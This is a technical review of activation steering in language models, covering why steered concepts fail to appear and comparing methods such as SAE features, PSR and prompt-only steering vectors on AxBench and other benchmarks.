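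Testing whether a higher steering strength only amplifies the same concept requires a different kind of judge. AxBench's concept judge checks only for the target concept, so if a vector began to produce another topic at a higher strength, the judge would record only that the target was missing. An evaluator could instead ask a judge to name the main topic or tone of each answer without telling it the target. If strength only amplified the concept, the judge would keep naming the same one as α increased, until the text broke down.

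## Why the concept sometimes fails to appear

Many steered answers follow the instruction but never express the concept. Raising the steering strength α sometimes fixes this, but it often fails because the vector's direction doesn't produce the concept or because the model's later computation cancels the vector's effect.

### Recognising a concept without producing it

AxBench tests most methods twice, once on detecting concepts in text and once on steering toward them. These are the averages over the four settings, with detection given as AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

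| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (overall score) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE, best detector among the features | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

DiffMean, linear probes and ReFT-r1 are almost tied on detection, but ReFT-r1 scores more than five times as high as probes on steering. The probes' steering score of 0.098 means that at least nine in ten of their answers got zero on at least one grade, even at the steering factor chosen for each concept.

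Wu and colleagues also tried to improve SAE steering by choosing features that detect concepts well. For each concept, they chose the feature that best separated training examples with the concept from those without it. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

A vector that detects a concept well can be poor at steering. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first number in h, and something unrelated adds the same random amount to the first and second numbers. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the random part, so the best probe points along (1, −1). Steering along it raises the first number but lowers the second by the same amount, even though the second number is unrelated to the concept. DiffMean averages out the random part and gives (1, 0).

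According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe can also rely on a cue that merely accompanies the concept, or on information that later layers never use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They compared two sets of SAE features. The first contained the features whose directions were closest to the probe's. The choice of the second was also based on how active each feature was. Changing the second set flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as changing the first.

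Sometimes the concept fails to appear because the probe is too weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing a direction associated with capitulation from each of three models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced how often the model flipped its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and weak probes can't explain the AxBench result, since its probes were excellent detectors.

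### Features that respond and features that act

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs did badly on AxBench at least partly because the machine-written labels behind its concepts tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the concept can fail to appear because features are chosen by what activates them. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make certain words more likely. One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 responds strongly to the word "primary". When they steered with it at medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" by mentioning a teacher. At high strength, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature in a later layer associated with hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose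 hair was a mess.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 words that a feature's direction would favour most if it reached the end of the network unchanged. They then steer strongly with the feature on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and look at whichever of those words the model now ranks highest:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. If "hair" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of 80%, the score is about 0.8. The "hair" feature scored 0.808 and the "primary" feature scored 0.000005. The test takes one steered run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

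Features in the first half of the network mostly had output scores near zero, and high scores were concentrated in the last third. Few features had both a high output score and a high input score, which measures how well the words that activate a feature match its list of 20 words. Steering with these few features often produced a related word instead of the expected one. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

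Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench run | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is right relative to the original AxBench run. But their unfiltered scores were already much higher than AxBench's, so the filter itself raised the average only from 0.340 to 0.508, about 50%. The rest of the gap comes from other differences. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and drew new instructions, some from different datasets. They also averaged each grade over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can only raise the score.

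The filter also changes which concepts the score covers. In a broader sample of features, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, and the threshold here is ten times stricter. The filtered score therefore covers a minority of concepts, probably those tied to particular words, while the ReFT-r1 score covers all of them. It would be fairer to score every method on the concepts that pass the filter.

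### Better labels or easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen, whose relabelled SAE features came close to LoRA's AxBench score, took their tags from eleven Stack Exchange sites. For each feature, they predicted that a post had a given tag if the feature was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored these predictions against the real tags using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of posts with the tag that the feature finds). They weighted the score as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so false positives reduce it sharply and it favours features that respond to little else.

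They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs. Steering with these pairs scored almost as high as prompting on the concept score alone.

Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing features that detect a tag well, the kind of selection that had failed in AxBench. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of their 500 concepts, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best 50 matches. Jørgensen and Hansen's stricter matching score may also have helped.

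New labels don't account for the whole improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original machine-written labels, the features their method had selected still steered better than random ones. The AxBench paper describes choosing the steering factor separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it used a single strength for all features. Using a single strength is therefore unlikely to explain AxBench's low SAE scores.

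Other evidence suggests that choosing SAE features well is difficult. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares whole SAEs and reports a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable their features are and how well they steer, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steers better only about 65% of the time. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, point to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar features. A method that ranks features by their activity can pick some of these and miss others that steer just as well. Adding the similar features improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method they tested, but typically by only about one percentage point. Splitting therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least for methods that already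 combine many features.

The original verdict on SAEs was therefore too harsh for the best features, but it still holds for the usual practice of looking up a concept in a list of labels and steering with the matching feature. Prompting still works better than SAE steering in both later studies. Neither study shows that SAEs can steer toward a concept chosen in advance, because both discard concepts that lack a suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it, so the improvement may not carry over to other models.

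### Vectors read from the wrong place

A steering vector depends on which activations go into it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention the same and changed only the source of the activations. They steered three models of seven to nine billion parameters toward 20 targets, including dogs, an angry tone, emojis and refusing to answer. For each target, they used 16 source texts and tried several standard ways of turning activations into a vector. An answer counted as a success if it expressed the target and was readable, whether or not it addressed the question.

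The source text could be a request for the target behaviour, an answer showing it, or both. They read the activations either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. These are the average success rates:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 48% | 33% |
| Request and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

The best source text for a steering vector contains no example of the behaviour. At the last token of a request for emojis, the model is about to write an answer full of them, whereas by the end of such an answer it has largely finished. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text that already shows the behaviour is a weaker source.

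An answer in an angry tone is a difficult test of this idea because the model is both expressing anger and preparing to express more. Ye and colleagues therefore also used tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the antonym of "big", where the task is over once the model writes "small". Vectors taken from just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

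Answer-based vectors seem to work partly because they contain some of the same signal as a vector read just before the behaviour begins. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the part that pointed in the same direction as that vector lowered success with the request-and-answer average from 52% to 31%.

Even the model's state just before an answer contains a lot of irrelevant information, such as the user's question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues ran each source text again without the request and examples that call for the target behaviour, then subtracted the resulting state from the original. On Gemma-2-9B, averaging these differences gave a success rate of 86%, compared with 60% for ordinary contrasts with negative examples and 29% without subtraction.

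These percentages are the best results over a range of layers and strengths, so they overstate what a single fixed setting would achieve. The ranking is more reliable. When the researchers chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, request-only vectors read at the last token still beat answer-only averages by 20 to 29 percentage points.

The result may help explain DiffMean's low score in AxBench, where the training instructions never ask for the concept. For example, nothing in a question about fixed assets indicates that the answer will mention casinos, so the only signal for the concept comes from the answer.

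*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports that averaging over the answer works better than reading the last token of the prompt, but this conflicts with the result above much less than it first appears to. Its answers follow prompts that ask for the behaviour, so the model is still carrying out a request as it writes. This setup is closer to the request-and-answer average in the table, which did almost as well as the best source overall and slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B.

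Averaging can also fail when a concept needs different directions for different questions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* measures this with granularity, which is the average cosine similarity between directions within one question divided by the average overall. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, granularity is 2. A granularity near 1 means that one direction suits every question about equally well. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best steering scores, but the correlation was −0.46, so granularity explains some, but far from all, of the difference between concepts.

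### A push too small to show in the text

A vector can point in the right direction and still have no visible effect. Suppose steering raises the probability of "bridge" tenfold at each step, from 0.001% to 0.01%. Only about 1% of 128-token answers would contain the word. If the probability reached 1% per step, about 72% would. This is one reason the concept can seem to appear suddenly as α increases, as the S-shaped curve for concept probability would also suggest. If the program always picks the most likely token, a word that rises from hundredth place to second still never appears.

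*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two reasoning models toward mathematical concepts on prompts unrelated to those concepts. The paper then ran each model on its own generated text without steering and measured how far the activations pointed toward the concept. Steering had shifted this measure in the intended direction for 36 of 53 concepts on the smaller model and 48 of 53 on the larger one. But in the smaller model's text, the concept's name appeared at most once in 10,000 words, with or without steering.

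A shift like this is useful evidence that the vector does something, but it doesn't much help someone who wants the concept in the answer. A judge looking for the concept would probably give the answer a zero.

### When later layers undo the push

*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a case where later layers may have cancelled the added vector. Steering toward happiness with a probe's direction at one layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes detected the steering signal at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

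They attribute the disappearance to self-repair, in which later layers correct the disturbance. Alternatively, the added vector could still be present but no longer lie along the direction that the later probes read, since each layer has its own probe. Steering at several layers also adds more in total, so stronger steering at a single layer might have worked too.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The researchers changed the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed. After a change at layer 6, the estimate almost returned to normal by the final layers, but an extreme change left a lasting difference. This fits the argument from normalisation, which implies that later blocks can cancel a small push but not an arbitrarily large one.

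Successful steering seems to depend on the vector surviving for most of the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between had already converted the vector into something else, the effect would remain. In all 14 cases tested, subtracting the vector removed the effect until around blocks 18 to 25, late in the network. Any layer before that point could therefore undo the steering by cancelling the vector.

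### When the model returns to the request

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* also measures how often a model corrects itself after starting on the steered topic. The researchers asked five models to explain 38 everyday and technical topics while steering them toward unrelated SAE features. An LLM judge split each answer wherever the model explicitly restarted, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt on how well it addressed the request and avoided the steered topic.

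In one answer, Llama-3.3-70B was steered with a feature for body positions and asked to explain how to calculate probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability reasonably well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. The model restarted and improved in 3.8% of its steered answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering.

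The model doesn't need to detect the vector to correct itself, since reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a correction. An unsteered copy of Llama, given the off-topic openings, corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering, so continued steering makes correction harder.

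What happens after the restart is less clear. When researchers measured the relevance of the model's continuations under steering, these scored 8.7 without any prior text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered model. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic text therefore explains only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might be especially helpful, or the act of correcting might change something inside the model.

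Explicit recovery, at a rate of 3.8% in Llama, is too rare to account for most missing concepts, although that figure excludes cases where the model drifts back without announcing it. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%. An operator whose system prompt tells an assistant to stay on topic could therefore accidentally work against steering toward an unrelated concept.

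Steering doesn't always fade over a long answer. *VERS* (2026) describes adding a vector at paragraph breaks to stop reasoning models from expressing doubt. This removed at least 99% of detected doubt at every position, up to the fiftieth paragraph. In an example from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the last token of the prompt made a model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. The text already written probably helps in these cases, because a refusal or a confident argument is easier to continue than an answer about body positions when the user has asked about probability.

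### Finding the cause of a particular failure

The judge may have missed the concept, so it makes sense to read a few answers before changing the vector. Jørgensen and Hansen found that an answer steered toward "training" repeated "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, but scored zero for the concept. Another answer, steered toward "cavalry", replaced a chicken with a horse and also scored zero.

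If the concept really is missing, it is useful to try steering toward a different concept that is known to work, with the same code and layer. If that fails too, the original vector may not be the problem. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) uses positive controls like this to help interpret failures in a study where directions that detected empathy gave at most partial control over it.

The following checks separate the remaining causes:

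| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the next word with and without steering | Words for the concept rise but remain rare | The push is too small |
| Same comparison | Words for something else rise | The label is wrong, or the source texts shared another trait |
| Build a new vector from the last token of requests for the concept | The concept appears | The old vector came from the wrong activations |
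| Grade the answer sentence by sentence | The concept appears, then disappears | The model returned to the request |

If steering barely changes the probabilities of any words, either later layers are cancelling the vector or they aren't using it. To find out which, an engineer can run the same text with and without steering, subtract one residual-stream vector from the other at each later layer, and measure how much of the difference still points along v. If that amount shrinks toward zero, later layers are cancelling the vector, and a larger α or steering at more layers may help. If it stays close to its original size, later layers aren't using the vector, and the engineer needs a different direction.

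## Adjusting how strongly and where to steer

Some failures require a new vector, but others happen because a good vector is added with the wrong strength, at the wrong tokens or at the wrong layers. Finding a better strength is the simplest fix because it leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

### Searching for a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps. The first is to find the largest α at which the output has not yet degenerated, and discard everything above it. Signs of degeneration include a few tokens holding almost all the probability, and predictions that hardly depend on the prompt, as the argument from normalisation predicts for very large α. The second step is to choose, from the remaining strengths, the one that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy loss.

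An engineer can find the cap with little compute by running a few unrelated requests at each strength and comparing the next-token probabilities, without sampling full answers or using a judge. The second step is harder because the result depends on what the budget measures, and higher loss doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. To keep the model following the instruction, it would make more sense to set a minimum instruct score, or a minimum accuracy on conditions that a program can check. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest the two-step search but don't test it.

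Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use a procedure that could serve for the second step. They set a target for coherence, which an LLM judge grades from 0 to 100, and search for the strength that meets it:

1. Start with a range for α from 0 to 10.
2. Generate answers at the midpoint and average their coherence.
3. If coherence is above the target, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
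4. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes about ten rounds.

They then take the two tested strengths whose coherence was just above and just below the target, and interpolate between them to estimate how strongly the model expresses the trait at the target coherence. This lets them compare methods at equal coherence. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as α rises, which is roughly true on average but can fail when the averages are noisy.

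Noise is a serious problem for AxBench's own rule, which tries 14 factors and keeps the best. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this step for one trained vector per concept on Gemma-2-9B, changing only which five of the ten requests were used to choose the factor. The overall score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. It rose to 1.022 when the factor was chosen on the same ten requests that were scored. Part of that increase is luck, but choosing from only five requests probably also lowered the earlier scores.

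Even a perfect search gives only one steering strength, α, per concept. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the preceding text, so the best α should differ between prompts, and probably between tokens in the same answer.

### Where a prompt acts

Heyman and Vandeputte looked for a better pattern in what happens when a model follows a steering prompt. They had the model write an answer with the steering prompt in place. Then they ran that same answer through the model twice, once after the full prompt and once after the user's request alone, and subtracted the residual-stream vectors at each token i:

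effect at token i = hᵢ with the steering prompt − hᵢ without it

Ordinary activation steering adds the same vector, αv, at every token, so it cannot reproduce this effect, which was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. In answers from Llama-3.2-3B with a prompt for sycophancy, the effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery. For example, if a user asks whether holidays have become too commercial, the word after "I" could begin an agreement or an objection, while the second half of a long word is usually already determined by the first.

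Layers that contributed to the effect at many tokens alternated with layers that contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. For eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large contribution or the one just after it. An engineer could therefore use a steering prompt to find a promising layer before trying any vectors.

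### Prompt Steering Replacement

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction per layer but varies the push from token to token:

h ← h + α × λ(h) × v

λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

The function λ is a gate that takes the dot product of the token's vector h and a learned vector w, adds a learned constant b, and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose h · w + b is 1.5 at the start of a sentence and −0.3 in the middle of a word. With α = 2, the first token receives a push of 3v and the second receives none. An operator can raise or lower α, which scales every push by the same factor.

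We have good reason to expect h to contain the information the gate needs, because a token can draw on a steering prompt only through attention, and the amount it draws depends on how well its vector matches the vectors of the prompt's tokens. The product h · w is a simple imitation of that match.

The single-layer version of PSR uses the formula at one layer. The all-layer version has a separate v, w and b for every layer and trains them together, so each layer receives vectors that the earlier layers have already changed. For Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer version uses about 300,000 numbers per concept, compared with 3,584 for an ordinary steering vector.

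Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training targets. The first matches activations by minimising the squared difference between the steered vectors and those the steering prompt produces, at the steered layer and all later ones. The second matches text by making the example answer as likely as possible. In their experiments on personality traits, they discarded examples where the prompt failed to bring out the trait or the answer was incoherent. PSR therefore learns only from successful prompting and could in principle do better than the prompts it imitates, but it has little to imitate if the model can't express the concept when prompted.

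Running PSR adds very little computation. Bao and colleagues count about 4n operations per token for a formula of this form, where n is the number of entries in h, and about 24n² for the main computations in a layer. For a model of this size, the overhead is well below 0.01%. Most of the computation is in training, which has to be repeated for every concept.

### What the gate adds on AxBench

Heyman and Vandeputte used AxBench's 500 concepts for layer 20 of each Gemma-2 model. These are the overall scores for the versions trained to match activations:

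| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Equal push, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Equal push, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

All-layer PSR beats prompting on both models, but by only 0.045 on the larger one. If scores vary between concepts as much as they do in Bao and colleagues' tests of other methods, that lead is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though the evidence is not strong.

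The gate contributes less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Adding it to all-layer steering raises the score by 0.088 on the smaller model and 0.067 on the larger one, while moving PSR from one layer to all of them raises it by 0.504 and 0.220. With a single layer on Gemma-2-9B, the gate makes no difference. The training target also matters, but its effect differs between the models. For single-layer PSR, matching the text gives 0.618 on the smaller model, far better than matching activations, but only 0.667 on the larger one, which is far worse. When all-layer steering is trained to match the text, adding the gate lowers the score on the smaller model from 0.792 to 0.690.

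The separate grades are more favourable to the gate:

| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-2-2B, equal push, all layers | 1.016 | 1.281 | 1.022 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PSR, all layers | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 |
| Gemma-2-9B, equal push, all layers | 1.260 | 1.550 | 1.044 |
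| Gemma-2-9B, PSR, all layers | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 |

The gate leaves many tokens alone, and on both models it recovers some of the instruct score that an equal push loses, with little change in the concept score. But PSR still loses more of the instruction than prompting does. On Gemma-2-2B, the instruct score falls by a third of a point, and PSR beats prompting overall only because it brings in the concept much more often. An operator who cares most about answering the user would do better with a prompt on that model. The tradeoff is much better on Gemma-2-9B, where the concept score rises by 0.147 and the instruct score falls by 0.115.

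The gate was more useful for personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination, and compared how strongly each method expressed the trait at the same coherence as prompting:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| DiffMean, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Equal push, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
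| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Equal push, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The gate adds 9 to 25 points when steering is applied to a single layer. When it is applied to all layers, the gate makes little difference on average, and steering with or without it scores close to prompting or ahead of it. Coherence is an awkward quality measure for hallucination, one of the three traits, because the judge's top grade requires an answer without hallucinations. Successful steering toward that trait therefore lowers the coherence score.

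An equal push at all layers works well even though prompting acts unevenly. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's effect was from the prompt's effect, as a fraction of the prompt's effect. An unsteered model has a value of 1, and lower values are closer to the prompt. Single-layer methods went above 1 at the layer where they added the vector, then fell below 1 at later layers, apparently because those layers moved some of the push to the tokens where a prompt would have acted. All-layer PSR came closest to the prompt. From layer 10 onward in Llama-3.2-3B, its effect on sycophancy was closer to the prompt's effect than the effect of a reworded prompt was.

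### Combining steering with a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested format conditions from IFEval, such as writing without capital letters. They treated the condition as the concept, removing it from the user's request and trying to make the model meet it through steering instead. A program checked whether the answer met the condition, and an LLM judge graded its coherence.

These are the accuracies for PSR trained to match the text, in per cent:

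| Model | Prompting | PSR, one layer | PSR, all layers | Prompting and one-layer PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Prompting alone usually beats steering alone, partly because five of the twelve kinds of condition include a detail that changes from request to request, such as the number of sections. PSR learns one direction for "several sections", with no way to specify whether the user wants two or five. When those five kinds were excluded, all-layer PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. For some of the remaining conditions, training barely reduced the gap between steered and prompted activations, so a single direction per layer may be too simple to reproduce the prompt's effect.

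Combining prompting with steering works much better than using either alone. Heyman and Vandeputte paired prompting with each of eight versions of steering on four models. All 32 combinations beat the same steering alone, and 31 beat prompting alone. Coherence usually fell slightly. For the combination in the table, it fell by 0.2 points on Gemma-2-9B and 6.0 on Mistral-7B.

Some of the vectors that helped had almost no effect without a prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, steering one layer with the same strength raised accuracy from 10.6% to 10.7% without a prompt, but from 66.8% to 74.2% with one. The belief account of Bigelow and colleagues would explain this, since the same amount of steering changes a behaviour's probability much more when the prompt has already brought it near 50%.

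This is encouraging for anyone who can use both methods, but the test covers only format conditions, and results might differ for a concept unrelated to the request. On a small model that often leaves out the concept when prompted, weak steering could add it with little harm to instruction following. On a larger model that already includes the concept, the same steering might only make the answer less relevant.

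### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues go further than PSR and don't steer any of the answer's tokens. Their method, the Prompt-Only Steering Vector (PrOSV), adds αv at one layer to the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt. In a chat model, most of these are formatting tokens around the request.

Steering four prompt tokens can affect a whole answer because each answer token uses keys and values stored for the prompt. When the model processes the prompt, it stores two vectors per token at each layer: a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Steering a prompt token changes its keys and values at later layers, and answer tokens draw on them to different degrees. This may be why PrOSV works without a gate. A steering prompt also influences the answer through attention to its tokens,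 so the model can vary the effect from one word to the next.

The two approaches are therefore more compatible than they seem. PSR computes where to steer, while PrOSV leaves that to the model's attention. Because PrOSV leaves most tokens unsteered, the proof that very strong steering makes a model ignore its prompt does not apply to it.

Bao and colleagues also replace the search for α with training. Their algorithm starts from a random v and a fairly large α, steers the model on one of 72 example answers at a time, and adjusts both α and v to make that answer more likely. The final α is the one they use, so there is no factor to choose afterwards. The difficulty is in keeping the two adjustments balanced. When α changes by Δα and v by Δv, the push changes by:

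Δα × v + α × Δv + Δα × Δv

If one of these terms is much larger than the others, training effectively updates only one of the two quantities, or becomes unstable. Bao and colleagues worked out how the terms grow with n, the number of entries in v. The entries of v should start at a size proportional to 1/√n and α at a size proportional to √n. The learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, should scale the same way. For Gemma-2-9B, where √n is about 60, they started α at about 120 and the entries of v at about 0.05. The theory gives only the proportions, so they still had to search for the exact settings, though only once per layer instead of once per concept.

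Bao and colleagues estimate that this search takes up to 768 more training runs than the older method, but learned strengths avoid the need to test 14 strengths for each vector. By this count, the avoided tests outnumber the extra training runs after about 55 concepts.

### Which prompt tokens to steer

To choose the tokens, Bao and colleagues compared different positions on ten concepts. For each position they searched over training settings and reported the highest overall score and the highest concept score, which could come from different settings. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

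| Steered tokens | Overall score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Whole prompt | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| First four | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Last four | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| First two and last two | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| First four and last four | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Steering the whole prompt gives the highest concept score and the lowest overall score. Bao and colleagues suggest that it shifts attention toward the concept and away from the request. This seems right, because it alters the tokens that state what the user wants. Steering only the first and last tokens leaves most of those tokens unsteered. Steering both groups together works better than steering either alone, and the same was true on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, but with only ten concepts, differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

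On the larger AxBench test, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen, the overall scores were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| All tokens, searched strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| All tokens, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| PrOSV, learned strength | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |

Learning the steering strength and steering fewer tokens both help on every model. Training PrOSV to prefer answers with the concept over answers without it raises the scores further, to 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102. The last score is 0.042 above prompting, but with 100 concepts that lead is only about one standard error. On Gemma-2-9B, PrOSV still scores well below both prompting and all-layer PSR.

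PrOSV still fails on some concepts. The ten with the lowest scores on Gemma-2-2B were all about code or mathematics, such as end-of-comment markers and HTML attributes. Most of them never appeared in the answers, and weaker steering can't help with those. The test requests are ordinary questions, so their answers rarely have a natural place for such concepts.

### The cost to other abilities

The strongest argument for PrOSV comes from tests of what else the model can still do. Bao and colleagues steered models toward 50 concepts while they took short versions of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

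| Method | Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| All tokens | 54.2 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 6.6 |
| PrOSV | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |

Steering every token almost destroys a model's ability to solve word problems, because these require several correct steps in a row and the steering can disrupt any of them. PrOSV preserves most of this ability but still reduces it much more than prompting does. The measured losses are slightly too large, because a model steered toward a coding concept sometimes wrote a correct program for the problem instead of stating the answer.

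On the word problems, PrOSV did worse than steering every token with the smaller model. Each prompt included five worked examples and ran to about 1,000 tokens, of which PrOSV steered only four. On Gemma-2-9B, its overall AxBench score was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for steering every token. On Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV scored higher, with 1.04 against 0.75. Prompting scored higher than both methods on both models. A small model steered with PrOSV may therefore stop expressing the concept in a long conversation, so the method is worth testing at realistic lengths before use.

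Bao and colleagues also rewrote the users' requests to forbid the concept. Prompting was the easiest method to override, and steering every token at full strength was the hardest. Whether this favours steering depends on whose wishes should come first. A company may not want users to switch off its assistant's tone, but when a user has a good reason to avoid a topic, steering that the user can't override makes the model fail to follow the instruction.

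Steering every token adds almost no computation at run time, so it matters little that PrOSV adds only 1/37 as much for a typical AxBench answer. The comparison with prompting matters slightly more. A 100-token steering prompt accounts for most of the computation spent reading the input when the request is 20 tokens long, but less than 1% when the request is 16,000 tokens long.

### Checking each token before accepting it

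A program can try the push at each token and withdraw it if the result looks wrong, instead of deciding in advance where to push. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) does this with a method called DIRECTER. Unlike concept steering, it aims to strengthen an instruction that is already in the prompt. It multiplies the stored keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which greatly changes how much later tokens attend to them.

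For each new token, DIRECTER works as follows:

1. Run the model without steering and note the probability of its most likely token.
2. Run it again with steering at every layer and note which token is now the most likely.
3. Accept the steered result if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own first choice.
4. Otherwise, halve the number of steered layers and try again. If no layers remain, use the unsteered result.

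Suppose a user asks for an answer without commas. At some point, the unsteered model gives a comma a 50% probability and the word "and" a 30% probability. If steering makes "and" the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts it, because 30% is more than half of the comma's 50%. If steering favours a word that had only a 1% probability, DIRECTER rejects it and tries again, steering 16 layers instead of 32, then 8, and so on.

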